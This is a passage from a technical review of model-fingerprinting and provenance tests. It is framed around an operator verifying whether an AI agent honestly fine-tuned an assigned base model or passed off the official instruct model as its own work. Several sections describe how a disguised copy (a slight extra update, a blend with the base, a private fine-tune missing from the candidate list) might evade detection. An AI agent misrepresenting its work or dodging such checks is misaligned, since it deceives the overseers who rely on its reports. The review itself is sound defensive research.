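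Zhang and colleagues argue that REEF flags unrelated models as related. They compared Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models on five sets of texts. The scores were between 0.19 and 0.24 on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but between 0.59 and 0.68 on film reviews. REEF counts two models as related above 0.5, so someone could support a false accusation by choosing the texts that give the highest score.

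Tang and colleagues found the problem even on TruthfulQA, and traced part of it to the CKA formula, which overestimates similarity when each hidden state contains many more numbers than there are texts. For two sets of random numbers, sized to represent 200 texts with 8,192 numbers per state, CKA gave 0.976, while a corrected formula gave 0.001.

Even with the corrected formula, seven pretrained models with no common origin had an average similarity of 0.69. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random ones, the average dropped to 0.46. Training seems to make models more alike, probably because they learn from similar text.

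The criticism holds, although its extent is uncertain. At a threshold of 0.5, REEF wrongly flagged all 672 unrelated pairs in Tang and colleagues' main test as related. Zhang and colleagues got low scores for unrelated pairs using the same source of questions, the same layer and the same number of samples. The two groups compared different pairs of models, but that hardly seems enough to explain such a large gap. On LeafBench, REEF found about 63% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, so its scores contain some information about descent.

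Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, measures how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. For every text and layer it records three numbers:

- the size of the layer's update, divided by the size of the hidden state it started from
- how much that ratio has changed since the previous layer
- the total distance between the current hidden state and the one the model began with.

All three measures depend only on lengths, which reordering doesn't affect. The method then subtracts the average over all texts at each layer, because that average may be common to many models, and puts the three measures on the same scale. It compares two models text by text and layer by layer, using cosine similarity, and averages the results. Models that score 0.5 or more count as related.

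The main test covered 56 models derived from seven pretrained models. Related pairs scored 0.887 on average and unrelated pairs 0.248, and TrFP classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly. The unrelated pairs included Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, so TrFP can tell apart two sizes from the same series.

The 672 correct rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, because eight versions of one model are nearly identical. As Thakur and Khoury point out about their own test, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of independent origins. Seven pretrained models form only 21 different pairings. Even if those were independent, 21 correct rejections would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 13%.

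### After fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and merging

A company that suspects a startup of taking its model wants a test that finds the relationship despite later changes. An operator that compares a submission with the assigned base model expects the two to be related. If they aren't, the agent has presumably submitted a different pretrained model. An operator whose test missed a real relationship would be accusing the agent falsely, so it needs to know which ordinary changes can hide one.

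The table shows how well the methods performed. The figures for direct comparison come from Tang and colleagues, who calculated the cosine similarity of corresponding weights.

| Change | Direct comparison (1 = same direction) | SELF, from Zhang and colleagues (related below 24) | Gate spectra, from He and colleagues (1 = most similar) | TrFP, from Tang and colleagues (related from 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
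| Official instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-7B | – | 0.6 | 1.00 | – |
| Specialising Qwen2.5-7B for programming | – | 21.0 | 0.97 | – |
| Training Llama-2-7B on 500 billion more tokens (Code Llama) | 0.53 | 12.7 | – | 1.00 |
| Pruning Llama-2-7B to 1.3 billion weights | 0.02 | 23.3 | – | 0.88 |
| Quantization | – | Below 0.1 | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Merging three models into one | 1.00 | 2.1 to 2.2 | – | 0.80 to 0.81 |

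Long further training hurts direct comparison most clearly, but TrFP gave practically the same score whether Llama-2-7B was trained on another 5 million tokens or another 700 billion. An agent with ten hours on one H100 could train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on very roughly a billion tokens, so an honest submission should be much easier to recognise than Code Llama.

Pruning, which removes weights or whole parts of a model, is the hardest change for SELF. The pruned Llama model came within one point of the threshold. After further pretraining, it was closer to the original again, at 16.8. A Mistral model that had lost six of its 32 layers scored 0.92 with the method from He and colleagues.

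Published figures for older methods call for some caution. For WizardMath-7B, a mathematical fine-tune of Llama-2-7B, Tang and colleagues report a direct similarity of 0.9996. Zhang and colleagues, citing the REEF paper, give 0.025 for the same method and model. The calculations must have differed, and a reader who saw only the second figure would conclude that direct comparison fails after modest fine-tuning.

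The merging results also give only limited evidence that the tests can identify a merged model's specific parents. Both groups tested EvoLLM-jp-7B against the three models merged to make it, and both detected all three. But all three are fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, so a test that recognised only this common ancestor would have given the same result. SELF's nearly equal distances, from 2.11 to 2.19, fit that explanation. SELF and the other methods tested all missed a merged model in LeafBench that contained only a small share of TinyLlama.

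Comparing weights can miss distillation, as it did with FuseLLM-7B. Its developers started from Llama-2-7B and also trained it to imitate the outputs of two other models. SELF measured its distance as 0.4 from Llama-2-7B, but 44.6 and 56.5 from the other two.

### A p-value in place of a threshold

The thresholds of 24, 0.9 and 0.5 have no guaranteed false positive rate. One way to get one is to compare the reference model with many models known to be unrelated, and flag a suspect only if it scores higher than all of them. Thakur and Khoury do this with a score based on products of feed-forward matrices. With Llama-2-7B as the reference, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.995 and Code Llama scored 0.336, while none of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004.

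The gap is large, but seven comparison models can support only a weak statistical claim. An unrelated suspect model would still have a one-in-eight chance of scoring highest. To guarantee a false positive rate of 0.1%, Thakur and Khoury would need 999 separately trained models with the same architecture.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, avoid this problem by shuffling the original model's hidden units to make the comparison models. Before pretraining, a developer fills the weights with random numbers. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary at that point, and standard training methods treat all units alike. If training had started from the same weights with the units shuffled, it would have produced the same final model in shuffled order. Every shuffled copy of a finished model is therefore as likely an outcome of its training as the model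 itself.

The test starts by assuming that two models came from independent random initialisations. It measures their similarity, then measures it again after each of, say, 99 shuffles of one model's hidden units. If the models are independent, the original order is no more likely than any shuffled order to give the highest similarity, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. If it does, the p-value is 0.01, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme when the starting assumption is true.

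Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, then checks whether units in the same position tend to pair up. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random ordering, whose statistics are known, so the test doesn't require repeated shuffling. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers into one.

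The test was applied to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 pairs with a common origin had p-values below 10<sup>−307</sup>, too small for the computer to represent. These included pairs with Llemma, which started from Llama 2 and was trained on about 750 billion more tokens.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two models with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the initialisation and the order of the data. They ran four tests at four points in training, and the lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027. Chance alone would produce about one value below 0.05 in 16 tests. Training on the same data therefore did not make the two independent models look related.

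The guarantee holds only if the units are in their original order. Zhu and colleagues developed another test that also works on reordered models and on models of different sizes. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. It could also identify which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1-8B when it pruned that model to make Llama 3.2-3B.

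Zhang and Goldstein obtain a p-value from the embeddings alone. They look for the rotation that best lines up the embeddings of one model with those of the other. If the models share an origin, the best rotation should be close to no rotation at all, or to a simple reordering, because training barely turns a model's internal coordinates. If *d* is the length of each embedding and *T* measures how closely the rotation matches the nearest reordering, from 0 up to *d*, their formula for the p-value is

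*d*! × *e*<sup>−*T*²/2</sup>.

The factor *d*! accounts for the number of reorderings the method could have picked. For *d* = 4,096, as in LLaMA-2-7B, the formula falls below 1 once *T* passes about 245, which is 6% of its value for a perfect match. At *T* = 300, the formula gives around 10<sup>−6,500</sup>. The method classified every pair in LeafBench correctly.

Both tests work because a model keeps traces of its random initialisation. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes fingerprints that differ between initialisations even when the data and its order are the same. It also reports a comparison of a model's real descendants with decoys, which came from a different initialisation but received the same further training. Earlier methods largely responded to similarity in the training texts, while the new fingerprint still identified the real descendants.

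### Parents and siblings look alike

Shared initialisation also prevents these tests from detecting the most likely substitution. An honest submission has the same random starting point as the official instruct model, so comparing the submission with the instruct model using Zhu and colleagues' test would give a p-value near zero whether or not the agent was honest. The test's exact false positive rate applies only to models with independent origins.

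Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot tell whether one model is a fine-tune of the other or both share a common ancestor. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two models came first. Chen and colleagues found that three earlier methods and their own basic spectral score gave high similarity scores to models with the same base.

The results from He and colleagues include a pair much like the one an operator would face, Hermes 3 and Aloe Beta, which are both fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B. Hermes 3 scored 1.0000 against the base model and Aloe Beta scored 0.9999. The two fine-tunes also scored 0.9999 against each other.

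## Can the agent's own fine-tune be told from the official one when both start from the same base?

Even an honest submission shares a base model with the official instruct model, so fingerprints of common ancestry match the two. The operator needs another way to tell whether a submission came directly from the base model or through the official instruct model.

Comparing the raw weights doesn't settle this either. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of eight models and found cosine similarities of about 0.99 or higher for all of them. The weights come mostly from pretraining, which both versions share. The operator can remove this shared part by subtracting the base model's weights, which leaves the change made by fine-tuning, often called a task vector after *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022).

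The subtraction works only between models with the same architecture whose hidden units are in the same order. Fine-tuning keeps that order, so a submission whose units are in a different order from its base model's needs an explanation.

### Two distances and an angle

Let *B*, *I* and *S* now stand for the weights of the base model, the official instruct model and the submission, each written as one long list of numbers. The length ‖*X*‖ of such a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. Dividing by the length of the official update, ‖*I* − *B*‖, gives two distances that mean the same thing for any model:

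*r* = ‖*S* − *B*‖ / ‖*I* − *B*‖ and *q* = ‖*S* − *I*‖ / ‖*I* − *B*‖.

The third number is *c*, the cosine between the submission's update *S* − *B* and the official update *I* − *B*. Since *B*, *I* and *S* are the corners of a triangle, the law of cosines connects all three:

*q*² = *r*² + 1 − 2*rc*.

To predict these numbers, the operator has to assume an angle between two independent updates. Random directions in a space with a billion dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.00003. Suppose the updates from independent fine-tunes are also nearly at right angles. An honest update half as long as the official one then makes a right angle with it at *B*, and the distance from *S* to *I* is √(1 + 0.5²), or about 1.12. If the agent instead starts from *I* and adds a small update of length 0.1, the right angle is at *I*, and the distance from *S* to *B*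 is √(1 + 0.1²), or about 1.005.

The numbers in this table are illustrations calculated from that assumption. Nobody measured them.

| Submission | Distance from the base model (*r*) | Distance from the official instruct model (*q*) | Cosine between the two updates (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the official instruct model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same copy with an extra update of length 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
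| Honest fine-tune with an update of length 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Even blend of the base and official instruct models | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Kimi K2.5's unaltered copy belongs in the top row. The operator needs the cosine as well as the distance from the base model, because that distance is 0.5 for both the blend and the honest fine-tune.

Blending the official model with its base doesn't necessarily make it worse. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) shrank the official update of Qwen3-0.6B to about three-quarters of its size, which moved the model about a quarter of the way back to its base. Accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 62.3% to 65.8%. If an agent submitted such a model, the cosine between its update and the official one would still be close to 1.

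The product of *r* and *c* estimates how much of the official update the submission contains. It is 1 for both copies, 0.5 for the even blend and 0 for the honest fine-tune. If an agent mixes one-tenth of the official model with nine-tenths of its own fine-tune, whose update is half as long as the official one, the product is 0.1 and the cosine is 0.22. Whether an operator could notice a cosine of 0.22 depends on how far the cosines of honest fine-tunes vary from zero.

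### How similar honest fine-tunes are

Two honest fine-tunes might well move in similar directions, since both have to teach the base model the format of a conversation. Altaf measured this by fine-tuning two small base models several times with the same optimiser settings. The instruction runs used 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of questions and answers, and the other runs used Wikipedia articles or Python code.

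| Training data of the two runs | Cosine for Qwen2.5-0.5B | Cosine for SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Different kinds (instructions, Wikipedia or code) | 0.003 to 0.006 | 0.003 to 0.004 |
| Two samples of Wikipedia | 0.080 | 0.329 |
| Two samples of code | 0.083 | 0.337 |
| Two samples of instructions | 0.189 | 0.420 |
| Code, with 97% of the first run's data also in the second | 0.448 | 0.676 |

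The right-angle assumption holds well for different kinds of data and fails for similar data. The two instruction runs on Qwen had 19% of their examples in common, which probably explains some of their similarity. Shared examples can't explain all of it, because the two Wikipedia runs shared only 1% of their text and still had a cosine of 0.080.

Altaf did not compare an official update with an outsider's fine-tune, which is the comparison an operator would most want. Official post-training uses far more data and several methods, so an honest agent's update would probably be less similar to it than Altaf's instruction runs were to each other. But some developers, including OLMo 2's, publish their post-training data. If an agent trains on that data, as it may be allowed to, its honest submission could have an unusually high cosine with the official update.

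If an honest fine-tune can reach a cosine of 0.42, the operator could not treat a cosine of 0.22 as proof of copying. Copies and lightly retrained copies would still be easy to identify, since they score 0.99 or more.

The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Altaf also compared the 16 strongest directions in each update, ignoring their signs. On Qwen, runs on different kinds of data overlapped by 0.20 to 0.22, compared with 0.04 for random directions, even though their cosines were below 0.01. Fine-tuning seems to use certain directions whatever the data, so measuring overlap would make unrelated runs look connected.

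The operator can set a threshold by honestly fine-tuning the base model many times and recording the cosine similarity between each resulting update and the official one. If it does 99 of these runs and flags only submissions that score higher than all of them, an honest submission produced in the same way has a 1 in 100 chance of being flagged. Rank and colleagues put the GPU cost of a ten-hour run at up to about $30, so 99 full-length runs would cost roughly $3,000, plus the agent's fees.

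A few honest runs may be enough to estimate roughly how much independent fine-tunes of the same base differ. *Model Stock* (2024) found that when image models were fine-tuned from the same base with different random seeds, their updates had nearly the same length and the angle between any two was nearly constant. Those models were all trained on the same data, but agents choose their own data and methods, so the honest runs have to cover a similar range of choices.

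### What low-rank training and rounding change

Many fine-tuning runs use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), including the Gemma run that Rank and colleagues describe step by step. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and, for each weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is the update. With a rank of 16, the update to a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix can use at most 16 independent directions instead of 2,048.

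Two LoRA runs can learn nearly the same thing and still have almost unrelated updates. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared 15 runs that differed only in random seed. The cosine similarity between two updates was 0.026, yet the changes in the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.934. One of LoRA's two thin matrices starts as random numbers and changes little during training, so it largely determines which directions the update can use. This helps the operator, because an honest LoRA run is unlikely to resemble the official update by accident.

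The evidence on LoRA is mixed. *Parameter Efficient Multi-task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization* (2023) found that LoRA updates for different tasks were more similar than updates from full fine-tuning. This could happen if the runs start from the same random matrix, because their updates would then share the same few directions. An operator should therefore include LoRA runs with different seeds when setting its threshold.

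If the agent used LoRA, the operator can also look for a clue about which model it started from by checking both *S* − *B* and *S* − *I*. In the seven official instruct updates that Altaf measured, 96 to 99% of the possible directions were at least 1% as strong as the strongest one. So if the agent trained a rank-16 LoRA on the base model, *S* − *B* has only 16 strong directions in each matrix, while *S* − *I* has many more. If it trained the LoRA on the official instruct model, *S* − *I* is the difference with 16 strong directions.

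Rounding obscures this pattern. Developers usually store weights as 16-bit numbers with only eight significant binary digits, so a small enough change disappears when the model is saved. According to *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), the change saved in one model's 16-bit weights had a cosine of just 0.26 with the LoRA update from training, and 0.12 in a lower-precision version of the model. A low cosine for a very small update may therefore mostly reflect rounding.

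But rounding can also reveal which model the agent started from. When Altaf first trained models with their weights kept in 16-bit form, 77 to 98% of the weights never changed. An agent that fine-tuned the official instruct model this way would leave most of its weights unchanged. Official post-training changes nearly every weight. In Qwen3-0.6B, only 1.5% of the weights Altaf examined were identical in the base and instruct versions. The operator can therefore count how many of the submission's weights exactly match each model. A submission that matches the official model in 80% of its weights and the base model in 2% almost certainly started from the official one.

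### Rebuilding the family tree

The operator can also try to trace which models were fine-tuned from which. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) defines a model tree as a base model and all its descendants, where each model except the base has one parent, the model it was fine-tuned from. The paper's method, MoTHer, sorts models into families and then works out the tree within each one. It links models whose weights are close and uses the kurtosis of the weights, a measure of how often extreme values occur, to decide which is the parent.

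A common way to choose the links is a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the models with the smallest total distance. With only *B*, *I* and *S*, it keeps the two shortest sides of the triangle. For the honest fine-tune in the table, the tree drops the side of length 1.12 between *S* and *I*, leaving both attached to the base model as siblings. For the disguised copy, it drops the side of length 1.005 between *S* and *B*, leaving the submission attached to the official model.

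If independent updates are at right angles, this works for any amount of training, because the longest side is always opposite the right angle. It can fail if honest updates have a positive cosine with the official one. The tree then attaches an honest submission to the official model whenever *r* is above 1 and

*r* > 1 / (2*c*).

At a cosine of 0.42, an honest update only has to be 1.19 times as long as the official one to cause this mistake. That could easily happen with Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose official update is only 1.2% as large as the weights, by Altaf's measurements. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figure is 12.7%, so an agent would have to change that model much more.

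The tree fails in another way for a blend, because a blend has two parents and the tree allows each model only one. For the even blend, the two shortest sides run from *B* to *S* and from *S* to *I*, so the tree shows the official instruct model as a child of the submission. The release dates rule that out, but no other tree would be correct either.

In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) built 25 family trees with known histories, each containing seven or nine models. A minimum spanning tree based on weight distances recovered every link in all of them. It did not give the direction of the links, but an operator knows which model is the base and can work out the directions from there. The conditions were favourable because every ancestor was available, no model was a blend of others, and all the fine-tuning used LoRA with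 the same training settings.

Ogawa and colleagues mainly wanted to recover a tree without access to the weights. Their method, TRACE-Edge, uses the probability that a model assigns to a known answer. Fine-tuning raises this probability for examples in the training data, and later fine-tunes inherit some of the increase. The probabilities should therefore rise clearly from parent to child on the task used to train the child, and stay about the same on the others. They would rise on two tasks from grandparent to grandchild, and fall from child to parent.

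The method scores each possible parent by taking the largest increase and subtracting the second-largest increase or the largest decrease, whichever is bigger. It then finds the tree with the highest total score. TRACE-Edge identified the right parent for 74% of models when it had the actual training examples, but only 56% when it had other examples of the same tasks. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models.

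If the developer has published its post-training data, an operator could check whether the submission assigns unusually high probabilities to those examples. A submission derived from the official instruct model should do so, unless later training has erased the effect. But the operator also has the weights, and using them would be a better test.

*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tests another behavioural method, which makes small changes to multiple-choice questions and records how each model's answer probabilities shift. The paper compared 22 models with up to 19 possible parents each, and the true parent ranked highest every time. True parents always scored above models from other families, but they scored above other members of the same family in only about 90% of pairings. Ranking the candidates for one submission therefore worked well, but using a single threshold for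 all submissions would have led to mistakes.

### A set of possible ancestors with a guaranteed error rate

Qiu and colleagues' method, Model Provenance Set, returns a set of candidates that should include all the true ancestors, rather than a single parent. It gives the submission and every candidate the same prompts and measures how much their responses differ. In one version, the distance on a prompt is 0 if the two models choose the same next token and 1 if they don't.

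The method then looks for a candidate that is closer to the submission than the rest of the pool. To test whether chance could explain the closeness, it shuffles the distances among the candidates 1,000 times, separately for each prompt. If a candidate is seldom as close in the shuffled data, the method moves it into the set and tests the remaining pool again. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out, so the set can be empty.

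If *M* is the set of true ancestors among the candidates and *M̂* is the set that the method returns, the guarantee is

Pr(*M* ⊆ *M̂*) ≥ 1 − *α*

as the number of prompts grows. With *α* = 0.05, the method should include every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. This limits how often it misses an ancestor. It doesn't limit how often the method includes an innocent model, which is the error that would harm an honest agent.

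The theorem assumes that the prompts are independent and that the distances satisfy mild statistical conditions. Its proof also requires a much stronger assumption, that the true ancestors are the candidates whose behaviour is closest to the submission's. Qiu and colleagues' measurements show that similarity falls from parent to grandparent, so a chain of two ancestors doesn't fit the proof exactly.

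The assumption is most doubtful in the operator's situation. Post-training teaches both an honest submission and the official instruct model to answer questions, so the submission might behave more like the official model than like the base model they share. The method would then add the official model to the set first, but the guarantee would still hold as long as the method added the base model afterwards.

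Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 455 models with up to three billion weights, using the parents that developers had declared on Hugging Face. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set it returned contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average, so it seldom included an extra model. Methods that tested each candidate separately became less accurate as the pool grew, because every additional candidate was another chance for a false match.

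But the other candidates in these tests were drawn at random from models that Qiu and colleagues counted as unrelated. An operator's pool would deliberately include the official instruct model and other fine-tunes of the same base. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the set tends to grow when other models from the true parent's family are about as similar to the submission as the parent is. An honest submission should give a set containing only the base model, and a submission derived from the official model should give a set containing both the base and the official model. Before relying on that difference, the operator would have to run the method on submissions it knows to be honest.

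### Sources that are not on the list

All of these comparisons need a copy of the suspected source. Some methods always choose one of the candidates. *Neural Lineage* (2024), for example, trains a network to divide a total probability of 1 among the candidate parents, so it cannot indicate that the true parent is missing. The provenance set can be empty, but its guarantee covers only the true ancestors that are among the candidates. If an agent copies a private fine-tune that is not among them, the method can return just the base model, which is also the correct result for honest work.

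Altaf found that the official supervised fine-tune of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model. Its real parent appeared to be a checkpoint from a later stage of pretraining, which was public, but on a separate branch of the same repository. The fine-tune had a cosine of 0.995 with that checkpoint. An operator should check that *B* and *I* are related before relying on *I* − *B*.

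A longer list of candidate models produces more false matches. If each of 500 candidates has a 0.1% chance of wrongly matching an honest submission, and the errors are independent, about 39% of honest submissions will match at least one candidate. The operator can correct for this by comparing each of its honest runs with the whole list, recording only the highest cosine, and setting the threshold from those values. The threshold then accounts for the number of candidates.

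The list doesn't have to include every version of a model. In OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8% of their size, and the two later stages changed them by less than half a percent each. If an agent submitted the version from before those stages, its update would still have a cosine of more than 0.99 with the final official update. If the agent copied someone's private fine-tune of the official instruct model, the copy's update from the base would still include the official one.

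The size of an update can raise suspicion even without a list. The official instruct updates that Altaf measured were between 1.2% and 12.7% as large as the weights. Updates for the code and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, which were trained for much longer, were 89% to 156% as large. A ten-hour run with ordinary settings is unlikely to change the weights that much.

A third party's modest fine-tune of the permitted base model would not stand out in this way. If its update had length 0.5 and was unrelated to the official one, the submission would have exactly the values in the honest row of the table, so no threshold could separate it from an honest submission.

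## Can a model's behaviour show whose model it is?

An operator cannot compare weights if the agent delivers its model only as a running service, as it might after training the model on a company's fine-tuning platform that does not release weights. The agent might also hand over weights that it has pruned or rearranged so heavily that subtracting the base model from them gives nothing useful. In either case, the operator can still send prompts to the model and study its answers. Those answers can also be evidence of distillation, which comparing weights cannot detect.

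Much of the research on behavioural tests concerns companies that sell access to models. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured ten commercial gateways, which resell many developers' models through one interface, and found that some silently substituted one model for another. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier survey in which 11 of 24 model services failed an identity check. Some of them advertised GPT-5 but served GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

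A customer objects if the model differs from the advertised one, while an operator objects if the submission is the same as a published one. Wrongly concluding that two models differ can therefore lead a customer to accuse an honest seller, or an operator to miss a copy.

### Asking the model its name

The quickest test is to ask the model what it is, but the answer may not come from the weights. Chat models receive each message inside a template, and the template can add instructions that the user never sees. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reproduces the template of Qwen2.5's instruct models, which inserts an instruction beginning "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" if the user supplies none. An agent could change the name by editing one line of a text file, and a model the agent had fine-tuned itself would probably still answer "Qwen" if it kept the template.

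Training can also change the name a model gives. If an agent trains a model on data that includes answers in which ChatGPT gives its name, the model may call itself ChatGPT even though none of its weights came from OpenAI. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an audit of methods for detecting model substitution in paid interfaces, treats a model's stated name as weak evidence.

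### Comparing answers

A better test uses many answers that have nothing to do with the model's name. The operator sends a set of prompts to the submission and to a suspected source, and counts how often their answers agree. Some agreement is inevitable, because most competent models complete "The capital of France is" with the same word. The operator therefore also measures how often unrelated models agree with the suspected source, and checks whether the submission agrees with it more often than they do. The test by Nikolić and colleagues works this way, using only the first token of each answer.

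How well a model's answers reveal its origin depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Zhang, Safronov and Martin put 40 random questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to Qwen2.5-7B, its official instruct version and the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B. The instruct version chose the same option as Qwen2.5-7B on 32 questions, and Qwen3-1.7B on 21. On 40 questions selected to reveal a model's origin, the figures were 39 and 10.

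Behavioural tests can check whether one model descends from another or whether two models behave exactly alike. A test of descent uses habits that survive fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model still matches its ancestor. If the aim is to establish identity, the test should detect fine-tuning.

An identity test has to decide whether two batches of answers could have come from the same model. A common way to do this is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts with a kernel, which is a rule that scores how similar two answers are. Its square is

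MMD² = (average similarity within batch 1) + (average similarity within batch 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches).

If one model produced both batches, answers from different batches are about as similar as answers from the same batch, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose the operator asks two models 50 times each to send an email, and lets them choose between three equivalent tools. The first model picks Gmail in 70% of its answers, Outlook in 20% and Yahoo in 10%. The second picks them in 40%, 50% and 10%. Let the kernel be 1 when two answers name the same tool and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is then 0.54 within the first batch, 0.42 within the second and 0.39 between them, so

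MMD² = 0.54 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.39 = 0.18.

With this kernel, the result always equals the sum of the squared differences between the shares, here 0.3² + 0.3² + 0².

To find out how large the MMD could be by chance, the operator mixes the 100 answers together, splits them at random into two batches of 50 and calculates the MMD again. It repeats this, say, 1,000 times. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the operator concludes that the models differ. When the models are identical and the answers independent, this test wrongly finds a difference about 5% of the time. In the example, shuffled batches would give about 0.02 on average, so 0.18 is strong evidence of a difference.

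### LLMPrint: prompts built around one base model

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, a test of whether one model descends from another. LLMPrint builds prompts that push a particular base model to choose between two words of the same kind, such as "cat" and "dog". Each prompt opens with an instruction to output a random word and ends with 20 tokens of apparent gibberish. A search program keeps replacing these tokens to meet two goals. The first is for the base model to give the first word only a slightly higher probability than the second, because an unrelated model is unlikely to reproduce such a fine balance. The second is for the first word to be more likely than all words outside the pair combined, so that fine-tuning doesn't easily make the model choose a third word.

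LLMPrint uses 300 of these prompts. The tester sends each one to the suspect model 100 times, notes which of the two words comes up more often, and counts how many of the 300 preferences match the base model's. Hu and colleagues set the threshold by measuring 13 unrelated models and adding 1.64 standard deviations to their average agreement. If agreement between unrelated models followed a bell curve, this threshold would wrongly flag 5% of them.

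In the test on Llama-3-8B, LLMPrint identified 94.4% of 90 post-trained descendants and flagged none of 373 unrelated models. Hu and colleagues ran two older methods on the same models. LLMmap, which recognises a model from its answers to a few fixed questions, identified 78.9% of the descendants and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the unrelated models. TRAP, which searches for prompts that make a model output a particular string, identified 59.6% and wrongly flagged 50.0%, which is only slightly better than chance.

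All 373 unrelated models descend from four other base models, so the perfect score on them is less impressive than it looks. The error rate also depends on the settings. On Llama-3-8B, sending each prompt 200 times instead of 100 raised the false positive rate to 9.3%.

Most of the descendants that LLMPrint missed did much worse on general tests than their base models. This matters because agents sometimes fail badly at training models. If an agent acts honestly but its training leaves the model producing garbage, LLMPrint might wrongly indicate that the agent used a different base model.

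LLMPrint also recognised 64 of 70 merged models that contained Llama-3-8B. An operator could use it to detect that an agent assigned SmolLM3 had submitted a Qwen model. But like the weight fingerprints for common ancestry, it cannot distinguish an honest submission from the official instruct model.

### Stemma: shared mistakes

Stemma, a method by Zhang, Safronov and Martin, fingerprints a model by its wrong answers. Any good model gives the right answer to an exam question, so right answers are weak evidence of origin. An unusual wrong answer that two models share is stronger evidence that they have a common origin.

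In this method, the tester asks the source model 3,000 MMLU questions, each four times with the answer options in rotated positions. The tester keeps a question if the source model chooses the same wrong option in more than half of the rotations and an unrelated model, Phi-3.5-mini, chooses that option in less than half. From these, the tester selects 40, favouring questions where the source model is most confident in its mistake and Phi rarely makes it. The tester then asks the suspect model the same 40 questions in all four rotations. The score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the source model's mistakes.

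Zhang, Safronov and Martin describe this as comparing decision regions. A model's choices divide all possible questions into regions, one for each answer option, and the 40 questions sample how closely two models' regions match. Only the chosen option counts, so the wording of an answer makes no difference.

Stemma was tested on 56 public models in seven families, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Three of the families were Qwen models of different sizes or generations, which are harder to tell apart than models from different developers. At a 1% false positive rate, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs. With 40 random questions, it found only 14.3%.

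The same study tested LLMPrint and got a very different result from Hu and colleagues. LLMPrint's AUC was only 0.516, compared with 0.967 for Stemma. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

To save computing time, Zhang, Safronov and Martin cut LLMPrint from 300 prompts to 100 and from 1,000 search steps to 200. The shorter search probably explains little of the gap, because Hu and colleagues still found 91% of descendants with 200 steps. The smaller number of prompts may explain more, and the prompt format is another likely cause. For the pretrained source models, Zhang, Safronov and Martin built fingerprints with bare prompts but sent most suspect models the same prompts inside a chat template.

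When every model received bare prompts, LLMPrint's AUC rose only to 0.625, so its accuracy remains in doubt. The AUC of the simple next-token test by Nikolić and colleagues rose from 0.556 to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. An operator that can run the submitted model can choose the prompt format, so the next-token test may be good enough. Stemma still did better when false accusations had to be rare. At a 1% false positive rate, it found 89.8% of related pairs, compared with 81.6% for the next-token test.

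Stemma counts any two members of a family as related, including two separate fine-tunes of one base model. A match with the official instruct model therefore doesn't show that a submission came from that model. Zhang and colleagues also warn against using a Stemma score as the only basis for an accusation.

### AgentProv: choosing between equivalent tools

AgentProv tests a model's identity through the tools it chooses to call. Wang and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with several tools that would work equally well, like the email services in the example above. They ask each model to do every task 50 times, shuffle the order of the tools each time, and keep the tool descriptions similar in length and structure. They compare the two models' choices with the MMD test, shuffling answers only within the same task. A full audit takes 1,000 queries and costs well under a dollar at typical prices.

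The method correctly reported a difference for all 630 possible pairs of 36 open models. It never reported a difference between two batches of answers from the same model.

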